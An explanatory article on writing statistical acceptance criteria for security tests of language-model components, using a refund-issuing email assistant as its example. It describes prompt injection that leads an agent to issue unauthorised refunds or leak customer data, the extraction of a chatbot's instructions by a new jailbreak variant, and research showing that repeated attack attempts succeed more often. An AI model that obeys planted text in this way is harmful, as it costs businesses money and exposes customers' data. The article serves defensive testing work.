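# Security acceptance testing for components with stochastic outputs

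## What an acceptance test assumes, and what sampling changes

Organisations use acceptance tests to decide whether to put software into use. The test comes at the end of development, and the person who judges it usually had no part in writing the software. A buyer may run one before paying, or a certifying body may test a product once so that many buyers can rely on the result. In government agencies and many large firms, an official must authorise a system before it may operate, and bases that decision largely on test evidence. All of them need an acceptance criterion, a written condition that the software must meet. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) glossary entry *acceptance criteria* leaves the judgement to a user, a customer or another authorised body. In a security acceptance test, the criterion states what an attacker must not be able to make the software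 do.

The component under test is the part of a system that someone submits for approval. If the software uses a language model, the component is the model together with its instructions, tools, filters and settings.

### The premise of a conventional test plan

A conventional test plan pairs each input with the output that the software must give. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026), a guide from the security-testing firm NVISO, gives the example of a discount function that must return 10 for a price of 100. If it does, the tester marks the test as passed and moves on. *System acceptance testing*, guidance from the Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), describes the expectation behind such plans for software without AI, which is that a system that passes every test is certain to meet its requirements.

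That assumption is too broad, since a plan covers only the inputs somebody thought of. It rests on a narrower, sounder one that testers seldom write down: software that has passed a test once will pass it again if the input and version stay the same.

Certification also assumes that an unchanged product will behave the same way when it is run again. Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, and its certificates cover only the versions and configurations that the evaluators examined. According to *What happens when a certified product changes?*, from the Common Criteria Users Forum (CCUF), even an update from version 1.0 to 1.0.1 takes a product outside its certificate, though a maintenance process can bring it back in. Under the terminology published for that process (Common Criteria, 2004), the same basic version on a new hardware platform also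 counts as a changed product. Under these rules, changing the product casts doubt on the verdict, but running the unchanged product again does not.

The assumption that a program behaves the same way on every run was never exactly true, even for conventional software. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, note that conventional programs also vary when several processes run at once or an outside service responds late, but engineers can usually control such variation. Programmers call a test flaky if it passes in one run and fails in the next with no change to the code. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, compare tests of language-model agents to flaky tests. The two look alike to the tester, but the comparison can mislead about the remedy. Many teams rerun a flaky test until it passes, assuming that the failure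 was an accident of the test. With a language model, the failure may be a true sample of how the component behaves, and replacing it with a passing rerun discards that evidence.

### An assistant that can issue refunds

Suppose a shop wants to deploy an email assistant. The assistant reads 200,000 customer emails a month, looks up orders and can issue refunds. The shop's security criterion is that text planted in an email must not cause the assistant to issue a refund or disclose another customer's data.

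Planted text of this kind, meant to make a model that reads it follow the attacker's instructions, is called a prompt injection. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the weakness to developers building systems that combine their trusted instructions and the untrusted email into one input, without clearly separating them. Security testers call the attack indirect if the text arrives in an email, a file or a web page, and direct if the attacker types it to the model as a user. A jailbreak, by contrast, is a prompt meant to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. The attacker who writes to the shop doesn't need that, because issuing refunds is the assistant's job and the attack only has to produce one that nobody should have received.

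### How a language model produces its output

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probabilities spread. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

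Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a support agent handles a refund dispute. Four candidate tokens stand for four possible next actions, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The formula gives these probabilities:

| Next action | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
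| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The scores are the same in every column. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 increases the probability of the least likely action, shown in the last row, from under one in a thousand draws to about one in thirteen. If that action is an unauthorised refund, the temperature change alone makes it about a hundred times as frequent.

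At temperature zero, the software normally picks the highest-scoring token every time instead of sampling, although hosted models can still vary from run to run. Some models, such as GPT-5, do not let the user set the temperature (*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, 2025).

The draws come from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose numbers look random but are fully determined by a starting number called the seed. Two runs with the same seed produce the same text if the model, input, settings and numerical conditions also match. In ordinary service, both the seed and the text differ from one request to the next.

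Sampling may change only the wording of a chatbot's reply. An agent's output also includes the commands that operate its tools, and only a few tokens separate a command to look up an order from a command to escalate the case. Each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next, and each action changes what the agent reads afterwards, so one different token early on can lead two runs on the same email to different outcomes.

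### What one pass shows

A trial is one run of the component on one input. A grader (a person, a program or another model) marks each trial as a pass or a failure. The failure probability for an input is the chance that a trial on that input ends in a security failure. Each trial gives one observation for estimating that probability, just as each toss of a coin gives one observation for estimating its chance of landing heads.

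Suppose the shop's assistant fails on a certain hostile email one time in twenty, and a much better assistant fails on it one time in a thousand. If a test runs the email once, the first assistant passes 95% of the time and the second passes 99.9% of the time. A pass is only about 1.05 times as likely from the better assistant, so the tester learns almost nothing from it about which one is being tested. A failure would be much more informative, because it is fifty times as likely from the worse one. In service, the first assistant would still produce one security failure on average for every twenty copies of that email.

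Testing becomes difficult in the parts of the component where the model's output determines what happens. Ma and colleagues divide such software into layers, and ordinary tests still suit the outermost layer, which holds the interfaces, tool connections and retry logic. For example, if the shop's code refuses any refund above the price of the order, a programmer can check that limit with an ordinary test.

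Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran each of 876 harmful requests twenty times on each of four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests drew more than one of the three possible verdicts (refused, partly complied or complied). For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the verdict from many runs 90.3% of the time at temperature 1 and 98.7% of the time at temperature 0.

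These numbers do not carry over to the email assistant. The models were small, the requests were openly harmful and contained no planted text, and some of the verdict changes came from the grader, itself a language model, and would have appeared even if the models had behaved identically each time. The overall pattern, which is more useful than the percentages, is that most requests got the same verdict every time and the instability was concentrated in a few areas. For example, 89% of the requests about copyrighted material were unstable, while none of those about self-harm were.

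### Two kinds of uncertainty

Two quite different assistants can have the same 5% failure rate when averaged over a set of hostile emails. One has a 5% chance of failing each time it processes a hostile email, whichever email it is. The other always fails on one in twenty of the emails and never on the rest.

Suppose one component has a 5% chance of failing each time it processes an email, while another always fails on one email in twenty and never on the rest. If a tester runs one email a hundred times, the first component will fail about five times. The second will fail either every time or never, and most testers would see no failures because they would have picked an email it handles safely. If the tester instead runs a hundred different emails once each, both components will fail about five times, so this test won't distinguish them.

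The uncertainty about the first component comes from randomness in the component. About the second it comes entirely from not knowing which inputs the component will meet. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two prediction noise and data noise and joins them by a standard identity, the law of total variance. Write p(x) for the failure probability on input x, and count each trial as 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Then

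total variance = variance of p(x) across inputs + average of p(x) × (1 − p(x)) over inputs

The total is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for both components. It comes entirely from the second term for the first component, and entirely from the first term for the second component.

Prediction noise and data noise also need different remedies. Repeating the same inputs averages out prediction noise, but only more inputs from the right population reduce data noise. Making the component deterministic does not reduce data noise. Wang gives the example of two deterministic models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. The second is not reliably better, because another 100 questions could easily have reversed the order.

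Even experts confuse the two. Wang finds well-known benchmarks whose published error bars come only from rerunning a fixed set of questions, so they cover only prediction noise. The opposite mistake is to try many inputs once each and treat a single pass on any of them as conclusive. NVISO describes a team whose chatbot had one rule, never to reveal its internal instructions. The team had tested it against known jailbreak patterns, but two days after launch a user extracted the instructions with a new variation. Rerunning the test suite might have caught nothing, because it did not contain that variation.

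### From one run to many

Security testers encountered this randomness early. In *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection*, an article from the security firm NCC Group, Selvi (2024) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a form field. A database is deterministic, so a tester can take its response to a given command as evidence of whether the vulnerability exists. Selvi planted an instruction in a language-model application, and it failed at first but succeeded when he repeated the identical text. He advised sending the same text, or slight variants, many times and then verifying each apparent success, because a model can invent a convincing list of "secret" instructions.

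In January 2025 NIST measured the effect of repeated attempts on a Claude model from October 2024. At the time, many evaluation frameworks judged an attack on one attempt. Across five malicious tasks, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, and the rate rose to 80% when each was tried 25 times. If every attack had had an independent 57% chance of working on each attempt, almost all would have succeeded within 25 attempts. Some attacks must therefore have failed nearly every time while others worked often, so the 57% average reflected both kinds of uncertainty.

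In software testing research, an oracle is the rule that decides whether an output is correct. Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, distinguish atomic oracles, which judge one run, from aggregated oracles, which combine several runs of the same input into one verdict. The combining rule depends on what is at stake. A majority of polite replies may satisfy a requirement of politeness, but a strict requirement, such as the shop's refund rule, should fail on any violation. Dobslaw and colleagues examined three popular open-source tools, Promptfoo, DeepEval and Giskard, and found that none could combine runs this way, because each treated every run as a separate result.

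Newer tools do better. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes agentrial, which runs an agent several times, reports a confidence interval (a range of plausible values for the underlying rate) and tests statistically whether a new version has become worse. Huo and colleagues now advise organisations to define acceptance criteria as distributions of outcomes rather than the result of a single run.

Testing practice has changed more slowly. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) surveys metamorphic testing, which checks whether related inputs give suitably related outputs. It found that studies of language models still often rely on one or a few runs, and it recommends repeating runs and reporting failure probabilities instead. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) reviews research in which product teams complain that the same test gives them different results.

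Many projects do not yet have the security tests for which the number of runs would matter. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 GitHub stars. Of these, 137 had conventional tests and 95 had some kind of security or safety test, often for matters such as blocked domains or file permissions. Only eight had tests aimed specifically at prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks. The study covers only the contents of public repositories, so developers may run other tests in private.

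## Writing the acceptance criterion: average case or worst case

The shop's rule that planted text must never cause a refund or a disclosure cannot serve as an acceptance criterion for a component with random outputs, because no number of passed trials can show that a failure will never happen. The rule also does not specify which emails it covers or what counts as a failure.

Bena, Anisetti and colleagues point out in *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications* that many properties of language-model applications, such as robustness, have no agreed definition or metric, and that their meaning depends on the task. Someone therefore has to define these properties for each application.

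### The parts of a criterion

A usable criterion specifies the failure, the unit of trial, the inputs, the tolerance, the confidence level and the attacker's budget. The tolerance is the highest failure probability the criterion allows. The confidence level is how often the statistical method would give a correct bound if testers repeated the whole test many times. The attacker's budget is the number of attempts, time, knowledge and access that the tester assumes an attacker has.

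For the email assistant, the shop could write:

| Part | The shop's wording |
|---|---|
| Failure | The assistant issues a refund that the shop's refund rules do not allow, or sends one customer's data to someone else |
| Trial | One hostile email, from its arrival to the assistant's last action, with no memory of earlier emails |
| Inputs | Genuine customer emails with planted text added, drawn in fixed proportions from a written list of attack types |
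| Tolerance | 0.1% per hostile email |
| Confidence level | 95% |
| Attacker's budget | Up to 25 practice emails for each planted text, seeing the replies but not the assistant's instructions |

The shop then accepts the assistant only if the test shows, at 95% confidence, that the failure probability is no more than 0.1% per hostile email.

The definition of failure leaves out the phrase "because of planted text", so a grader only has to compare the refund with the order record and the shop's rules, not work out why the model acted as it did. If the model orders an excessive refund and the shop's code blocks it, the trial is a pass under this definition, because the code is part of the component and no refund went out. A shop that expects to loosen the code later might prefer to count the blocked command as a failure.

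A poor choice of unit can make the criterion worthless. Suppose 100 of the 200,000 emails a month carry planted text and all of those attacks succeed. The failure rate is then 100% per hostile email but only 0.05% per email, so an assistant with no defence would meet a tolerance of 0.1% per email. An assistant that meets the shop's criterion would fail on average no more than once in ten months at that volume, provided that the attackers' emails resemble the ones in the test.

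The budget affects how the tester prepares the inputs. An assistant may already resist every attack on a public list, so a test that copies the list may show very little. Practice emails let the tester adjust each planted text to the assistant being tested before the counted trials begin.

The shop needs a separate limit on mistakes with genuine customers. Otherwise an assistant that ignored every email would pass, since it would never issue a wrong refund.

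### One input, an average or every input

Let p(x) again be the failure probability on input x, and let τ be the tolerance. A guarantee for a single input x₀ has the form

p(x₀) ≤ τ

A tester can support it by running that input many times, but it covers no other input. An average-case guarantee bounds the failure probability averaged over an input distribution D, where D(x) is the probability of drawing input x:

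Σ D(x) p(x) ≤ τ

To support this one, the tester draws fresh inputs from D and runs them. A worst-case guarantee covers every input in a set S, including those an attacker would choose:

p(x) ≤ τ for every x in S

If the worst-case guarantee holds, the average-case guarantee holds too, for any distribution over S. The reverse is not true.

An assistant might always fail on one of 1,000 equally likely hostile emails and never on the other 999. Its average failure probability is 0.1%, which is within the shop's tolerance, but an attacker who finds the one bad email will succeed every time and can pass it on to others. A different assistant might fail 0.1% of the time on each of the 1,000 emails. Its average is the same, but an attacker has only a one in a thousand chance per attempt, whichever of the emails they send.

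An average limits the worst case only weakly. With N equally likely inputs, the worst failure probability can be up to N times the average. To guarantee 0.1% on each of the 1,000 emails from the average alone, the shop would have to show an average of 0.0001%. Real attackers can also write emails outside those 1,000. No tester can run every possible email, so a worst-case guarantee over all of them would need a proof rather than a sample.

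The shop's criterion is therefore an average-case one, even though every email in the test is hostile. The shop can strengthen it by applying the tolerance to each attack type separately. If Dₖ is the distribution of emails within type k, the condition becomes

Σ Dₖ(x) p(x) ≤ τ for every type k

An attacker then gains nothing by switching to the type on the list that the component resists least. Some texts may still work far better than the average for their type, and the list may omit a type. The test must also be larger, because each type needs enough trials of its own.

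### How biometric certification handles attacks

A fingerprint reader also gives variable results. The same finger produces a slightly different image each time, and the reader accepts the finger if the image is close enough to the stored one. Certification bodies approve these readers knowing that the readers will sometimes be wrong.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association, publishes standards for signing in without passwords and certifies biometric components against them. Under the FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025), an accredited laboratory measures three rates. The false reject rate is the share of genuine attempts that the reader turns away. The false accept rate is the share of strangers it lets in when they simply present their own finger or face. The impostor attack presentation accept rate is the share of deliberate attacks, such as fake fingers, that succeed,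 and the laboratory calculates it separately for each type of attack. Version 4.1 is the active one in the FIDO Alliance's *Resource Documentation*, and it sets these limits for biometric components:

| | Level 1 | Level 1+ | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the error-rate test | 25 | 245 | 25 | 245 |
| False accept rate | 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
| False reject rate | 7% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
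| Success rate for each attack type | 15% | 15% | 7% | 7% |

For false accepts and false rejects, the Alliance requires the upper end of an 80% confidence bound to be within the limit. In its simulation of a test with 245 people and 298,900 comparisons, a reader could make about 23 false accepts and still meet the 0.01% limit, but only about 17 if the confidence level were 95%. A requirement that states a tolerance is therefore incomplete unless it also states a confidence level.

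For the attack test, the laboratory selects fourteen attack types, makes a fake of each type for each of 15 people, and presents every fake ten times. That gives 150 attempts per type, of which at most 10 may succeed under the 7% limit and at most 22 under the 15% limit. In this test the FIDO Alliance compares the measured rate with the limit without a confidence bound, so a reader whose true rate is somewhat above 7% could still pass.

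The choice of attack types sets how much time, skill and equipment the test assumes an attacker has. An untrained person could prepare six of the fourteen types, such as holding up a printed photograph of a face, within a day using ordinary equipment. The other eight, such as moulding a fingerprint in gelatin, take some skill and up to a week, and the laboratory must tailor four of them to the product's technology. The test leaves out attacks that need experts and more than a week, such as 3D-printed fingers.

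For products that compare a selfie with the photograph on an identity document, the Alliance limits the attack success rate to 7% for each attack type and 4% for all attempts together. The overall limit would not be enough alone. If one type succeeded in 80 of its 150 attempts and the other thirteen never succeeded, the overall rate would be 3.8%, but attackers could use the type that worked 53% of the time.

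The attack rate comes from ISO/IEC 30107-3 (ISO/IEC, 2023), the international standard for testing how well biometric systems detect fakes. The standard covers only attacks at the sensor, not the security of the overall system. ISO/IEC recommends testing in rounds to discover which fakes work, since both attack types and individual fakes of the same type vary widely.

The FIDO Alliance warns that the false accept rate gives no information about a dedicated attack, because the strangers in that test make no effort to pass as someone else. Similarly, the shop could learn from a month of ordinary mail how often the email assistant misreads a refund request, but not how it handles planted text.

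The comparison with biometrics fails in three ways. A fake finger takes hours or days to make and requires a copy of the owner's fingerprint, whereas anyone can reword a planted instruction in seconds and send it to thousands of shops. Fake fingers also fall into fairly stable types by material, such as gelatin or silicone. Text has no such natural divisions, so a good result on "instructions hidden in a forwarded message" may not hold for the next variation. Finally, the Alliance relies on limits to repeated attempts. It requires them in sign-in devices and caps identity checks at five. The shop can't easily impose such limits, since an attacker can write from a new address each time.

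These differences also explain why the shop should not borrow the 7% figure. It may be tolerable for a device that an attacker must first get hold of and can try only a few times, but anyone can send a message to an email address.

### How laboratories validate random number generators

Cryptographic software needs unpredictable numbers, which ultimately come from an entropy source, usually a noisy physical process. NIST's recommendation SP 800-90B sets design requirements and validation tests for these sources. Because the output is supposed to vary, the tester cannot compare it with an expected value.

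The recommendation measures unpredictability as min-entropy. If the most likely output has probability p, the min-entropy is −log₂ p bits. A fair coin gives one bit per toss, and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time gives about 0.74. Min-entropy is a worst-case measure of guessing because it assumes the attacker always makes the best guess.

A laboratory analyses the source's design as well as its output. According to *Cryptographic Testing*, a page by the testing laboratory atsec, the statistical part uses one million samples from a continuous run and another million from 1,000 restarts, with 1,000 samples taken after each restart. A source might look random over one long run but begin in nearly the same way each time it is switched on, which the continuous run alone would miss.

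The slide presentation *Care and Feeding of SP800-90B* describes one check on the restart data. The tester arranges the samples in a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, counts how often the most common symbol appears in each row and column, and takes the largest count. The tester then calculates the probability of a count that large if the source works as claimed. If that probability is too low, the source gets no entropy credit. The check is meant to fail a sound source only 1% of the time.

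Such an error is a false rejection, which means refusing a component whose failure probability is within the tolerance or, here, a source that works as claimed. A false acceptance means approving a component that should have failed. Kelsey (2023), in a talk for NIST, describes the same two errors in the health tests that entropy sources run on themselves while in use. A false alarm makes a product unreliable, a silent failure makes it insecure, and any cutoff trades one error against the other.

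In practice, the error rates can differ from the intended ones. UL's *SP800-90B final comments* (2019) warned that the restart check would fail certain kinds of working source much more often than planned. By contrast, Hill (2024) found in *The SP 800-90B Approved Health Tests and Their Cutoffs* that the standard cutoffs give the health tests little power to detect a failure in most designs. Designers may choose stronger cutoffs, but they have to know they need them. A team that copies a standard formula for its own test also risks unintended error rates if its trials do not fit the formula's assumptions.

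Entropy validation shows that a security body can approve a random component on statistical evidence. It is less helpful for prompt injection, because an entropy source takes no input from an attacker. All its samples come from one process, so taking more of them improves the estimate of that process. A language model's output distribution depends on its input, so the shop would learn little about the next email from a million runs on one. The laboratory can also ask the designer to explain why the physical source is unpredictable. The shop has no comparable explanation to help it estimate how often a model will obey planted text.

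### A tolerance fixed by an authority

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a general procedure for AI systems, modelled on aircraft certification. In the first stage, a public authority fixes the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs the certificate covers. In the second, a statistical tool calculates an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes only if this bound does not exceed the acceptable probability. Levy and Perl argue that major AI regulations require systems to be acceptably safe without quantifying acceptable safety or giving a method for checking it.

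Their tools are called RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) was built for neural networks that sort inputs into categories. It starts with one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and generates many random variations within an agreed size. For each variation, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It then tests whether those scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and transforms them mathematically if they do not. It uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would cross a chosen confidence threshold.

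gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of inputs from one category and averages the results. It then adds a safety margin based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to fall from the true one. The result is an average-case guarantee for the category.

RoMA excludes malicious attacks by design. It treats failures as accidents, as aviation engineers treat a failing part, and Levy and Perl do not claim that it measures resistance to hostile actors. It might help the shop estimate how often typing errors or unusual formatting confuse the assistant, but it could not certify the assistant against planted text, which the shop's criterion covers.

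When researchers simulated typing errors in language model inputs by changing single characters, the confidence scores often failed the test for a normal distribution even after transformation, so the formal guarantee did not apply. In an exhaustive check, RoMA's estimates still came within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, for example 94.44% against 94.61%. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but an error of 0.17 points is larger than the shop's entire tolerance of 0.1%.

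Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with a car's emergency braking system and use an aviation limit of one failure in a billion operating hours. They describe the steps but report no measured result for a real system. The aviation limit is per hour, while gRoMA works with images, so the criterion would also need a conversion between hours and images.

The size of the test is a more serious obstacle. Using Hoeffding's inequality to show that the failure probability is below δ, with error probability α, requires at least ln(1/α) / (2δ²) inputs, even if the measured failure rate is zero. Showing a rate below one in a billion at 99% confidence requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs, or about 73,000 years of testing at a million inputs a second. The shop's 0.1% at 95% confidence requires about 1.5 million. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and may cause developers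 to abandon systems that are safe enough.

They also suggest dividing the total tolerance among conditions, such as glare or a scratched lens, and weighting each by how often it occurs. This works for weather and wear, but attackers can change the weights. Suppose 90% of hostile emails to the shop have planted text in the body and succeed 0.01% of the time, while 10% have it in an attachment and succeed 0.5% of the time. The weighted average is 0.059%, within the tolerance. Once attackers notice that attachments work better and use only those, the failure rate rises to 0.5%, five times the tolerance.

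The order of the two stages is the most useful part of the proposal for security testing, because if the shop fixes the number before the test, nobody can adjust it afterwards to suit the result.

### Criteria written as programs

A criterion written in ordinary prose may be ambiguous about how to draw the inputs. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) removes much of that ambiguity with a programming language for probabilistic specifications. Such a specification might require that responses to a given distribution of harmful prompts be safe with probability at least 0.99.

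A Lumos program describes how to generate one random trial and how to judge it. In one example, the program contains a network of questions meant to draw out harmful answers, with links between those of similar meaning. It picks a question at random, then a linked question, then a third, and puts them to the model as one conversation. An external grader marks each reply, and the trial passes only if all three are safe. Lumos runs as many trials as the programmer specifies and calculates a confidence interval for the pass probability. Readers of the program can see that each trial is one conversation.

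The interval is valid only if the trials are independent and come from the same distribution. Each run must therefore start from the same state, with no stored replies from earlier runs, and the grader must not change during the test. If the grader is a language model, it must grade each run in a fresh session. The calculation also assumes the grader's marks are right, and Chaudhary and colleagues leave improving graders to other research.

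The shop could write its criterion as a program that draws a genuine customer email, an attack type, a planted text and a position for that text, then runs the assistant and compares any refund with the order record.

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test two models that answer questions about images, in simulated driving scenes. From 200 samples per scenario, they calculated 95% confidence intervals for the probability of a correct answer. On the question of whether a right turn was possible, Qwen2-VL's interval was 78% to 88% in clear weather but 3% to 10% in heavy rain. They call this a critical safety failure, but in all of these scenes the road was clear and the correct answer was "yes". In the example they show, the model advised against the turn because visibility was poor, which they describe as more cautious than necessary. The same answers would have passed if the criterion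 had defined failure as recommending a dangerous manoeuvre.

The results are more worrying in the braking scenario, where the program placed a barrier in front of the car in some scenes but not others, then prompted the model to judge whether the car needed to stop. In clear weather, the other model, Llava, had only a 19% to 30% probability of being right. In one scene, its output described the road as clear when a barrier was directly ahead.

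In a separate experiment, Chaudhary and colleagues tested whether two small models, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 billion), would reveal private email addresses. They took prompts from a collection of emails from the energy company Enron and put randomly mixed jailbreak instructions in front of them. They first took one reply to each prompt, as in an ordinary test, and the interval for the probability of keeping the address private was 94–99% for both models. They then used a tool called Beaver, which bounds the probability of a leak over all the replies a model could generate to a prompt. Averaged over ten specifications, the interval fell to 39–90% for Llama and 52–76% for Qwen, so Qwen had on average at least a 24% chance of revealing an address.

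The two sets of figures differ so much because the sampled replies came from each model's default method of choosing tokens, which need not follow the full probability distribution that Beaver examined. If a team tests the default method and later changes it, the better figure may no longer apply.

Even the privacy result is an average, because the program chose jailbreak instructions at random, whereas an attacker would keep the combination that worked best. A Lumos program can represent some adaptive behaviour, such as choosing the next question based on the model's last reply, but the guarantee then applies only to attackers who follow that strategy.

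### Who sets the tolerance, and whether it can be above zero

Levy and Perl say that developers should not choose the tolerance, because it is a judgement about how much harm other people must accept. They compare it to a speed limit, which society sets knowing that some accidents will still happen. Developers also have an interest in choosing a tolerance that their product can meet.

Biometric certification partly addresses that conflict of interest. The FIDO Alliance sets the limits for all vendors, and an accredited laboratory runs the test. The vendor may choose how strict its reader is, but must use the same setting for the security tests and the test of genuine users, so it can't pass the first with a very strict reader and the second with a very lenient one. The shop should likewise use the same assistant instructions and settings when it tests hostile and genuine emails.

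A test with 25 people allows only 300 pairings of different people, far too few to confirm a false accept rate of one in 10,000. At Levels 1 and 2, the vendor therefore has to document that rate with its own data, and the laboratory checks the vendor's report for consistency.

An outside authority may not be making a purely moral choice either. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reported that draft NIST guidance would tighten the limit for false matches from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. The stated reasons were that the technology had improved and that other standards, such as FIDO's, already used the lower figure. The limit moved because products could now meet a stricter one, and presumably not because people had become less willing to accept errors.

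No major jurisdiction has set a figure of the kind that Levy and Perl want, so for now the organisation that deploys the component usually chooses one. That seems reasonable for refunds, because the shop loses the money and can weigh the loss against the cost of handling emails by hand. But a disclosure harms customers who had no say in the choice, and the shop has a reason to underestimate that harm. The shop could keep 0.1% as the limit for both failures together and set a much lower limit for disclosures, preferably one that its data protection officer or a regulator has approved.

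Many security engineers would object to any tolerance above zero. They normally fix a known vulnerability however rarely it works, and "one attack in a thousand may succeed" sounds like permission to leave it in place. Speed limits and aviation only partly answer this objection because neither involves an attacker looking for the weakest point in the rules. The biometric attack limits are a better precedent because they account for deliberate attacks, though only of certain types.

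But a criterion of zero failures also implies a tolerance, which depends on the number of trials. A test with N trials and no failures shows only that the failure probability is below about 3/N at 95% confidence, by a standard approximation that the FIDO Alliance also uses. Zero failures in 100 trials is compatible with a failure probability of almost 3%, thirty times the shop's tolerance. A team that requires zero failures but runs only 100 trials therefore accepts a much higher risk than a team that sets a tolerance of 0.1% and runs enough trials to support it.

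The objection is right about failures that testers have already found. If a planted text produces a refund during the test, the shop should treat it as a vulnerability and try to fix it, even if the overall failure rate is within the tolerance. The tolerance is for undiscovered failures. Where conventional code can enforce a rule, such as capping refunds at the price of the order, the shop can still require that the rule hold every time.

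## Fixing what is tested: versions, settings and seeds

The shop's test will measure the failure rate of one assistant with a specific model, instructions and settings. If someone raises the temperature or rewrites the instructions, the measured rate may no longer apply. The tester therefore needs to record the configuration in enough detail for someone else to rebuild the same assistant and check the result.

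### The configuration record

Hydari and Iqbal list the layers at which variation can enter an agent's behaviour. These include the drawing of tokens, the servers that run the model, the assembly of the text the model reads, the code that turns its output into actions, and the outside tools and data. A seed controls only the drawing of tokens, so the record needs entries for the other layers too. For the email assistant, the shop could record:

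| Part | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, or a hash of the weights file, and the number format used in calculations |
| Instructions | Full text, plus the template that combines it with the customer's email |
| Tools | Definitions, permissions and code version of the order lookup and the refund command |
| Data | A copy of the order database and the date the assistant sees |
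| Filters and rules | Versions and thresholds of all filters, the refund cap, and the rules for retries |
| Sampling | Temperature, any cut-off that removes unlikely tokens before the draw, and the seed of each trial |
| Serving | Serving software and version, type and number of processors, and how the server groups requests |

Testers can easily overlook the need to keep the data fixed. Suppose a planted text makes the assistant refund an order during the test, and the tester repeats the run a day later. The database now shows the order as refunded, so the refund tool rejects the request and the run passes, even though the assistant followed the attacker's instruction again. Hydari and Iqbal recommend rerunning against a snapshot of the data or recorded tool replies.

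An organization that runs the model on its own servers can identify the weights by a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. If any part of the file changes, so does the hash. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, proposes a similar machine-readable record for advanced AI systems. That record also includes the training data and training code, because its aim is to let outsiders rebuild a model from scratch. An acceptance tester can leave those out, since the finished weights determine how the model scores tokens.

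The processors are worth recording because they can affect the result. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature zero on twelve set-ups. The set-ups differed in the type and number of graphics processors and in the number of requests processed together. In a common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups. In a 32-bit format, its accuracy was identical on all twelve.

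That model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes out long chains of reasoning, which give small differences more chances to grow. The two models without such reasoning varied by less than 2 points on the same problems. Yuan and colleagues tested the models on mathematics and programming, so their figures don't show how much changing the GPU would alter the rate of wrongful refunds.

### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

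Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the output of most hosted models still varies from run to run. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces this variation to the way computers add numbers.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a total can depend on the order of addition. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then loses the second 4 in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010.

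A model's token scores come from many long sums, which a GPU spreads over small processing units called cores. When the server processes a large batch of requests together, there are enough sums to give each core whole ones. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum into pieces, adds the pieces on separate cores and combines the partial totals. The order of addition therefore depends on the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The user can't see or control that number.

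The resulting differences in the scores are tiny and usually don't change which token ranks first, but they can when two tokens are almost tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the leading candidates were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91% in one run, and "have" at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64% in another. Once the runs have chosen different tokens, each continues from a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared replies from Llama 3.1 8B with and without batching. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, but after the first difference the two replies had little in common.

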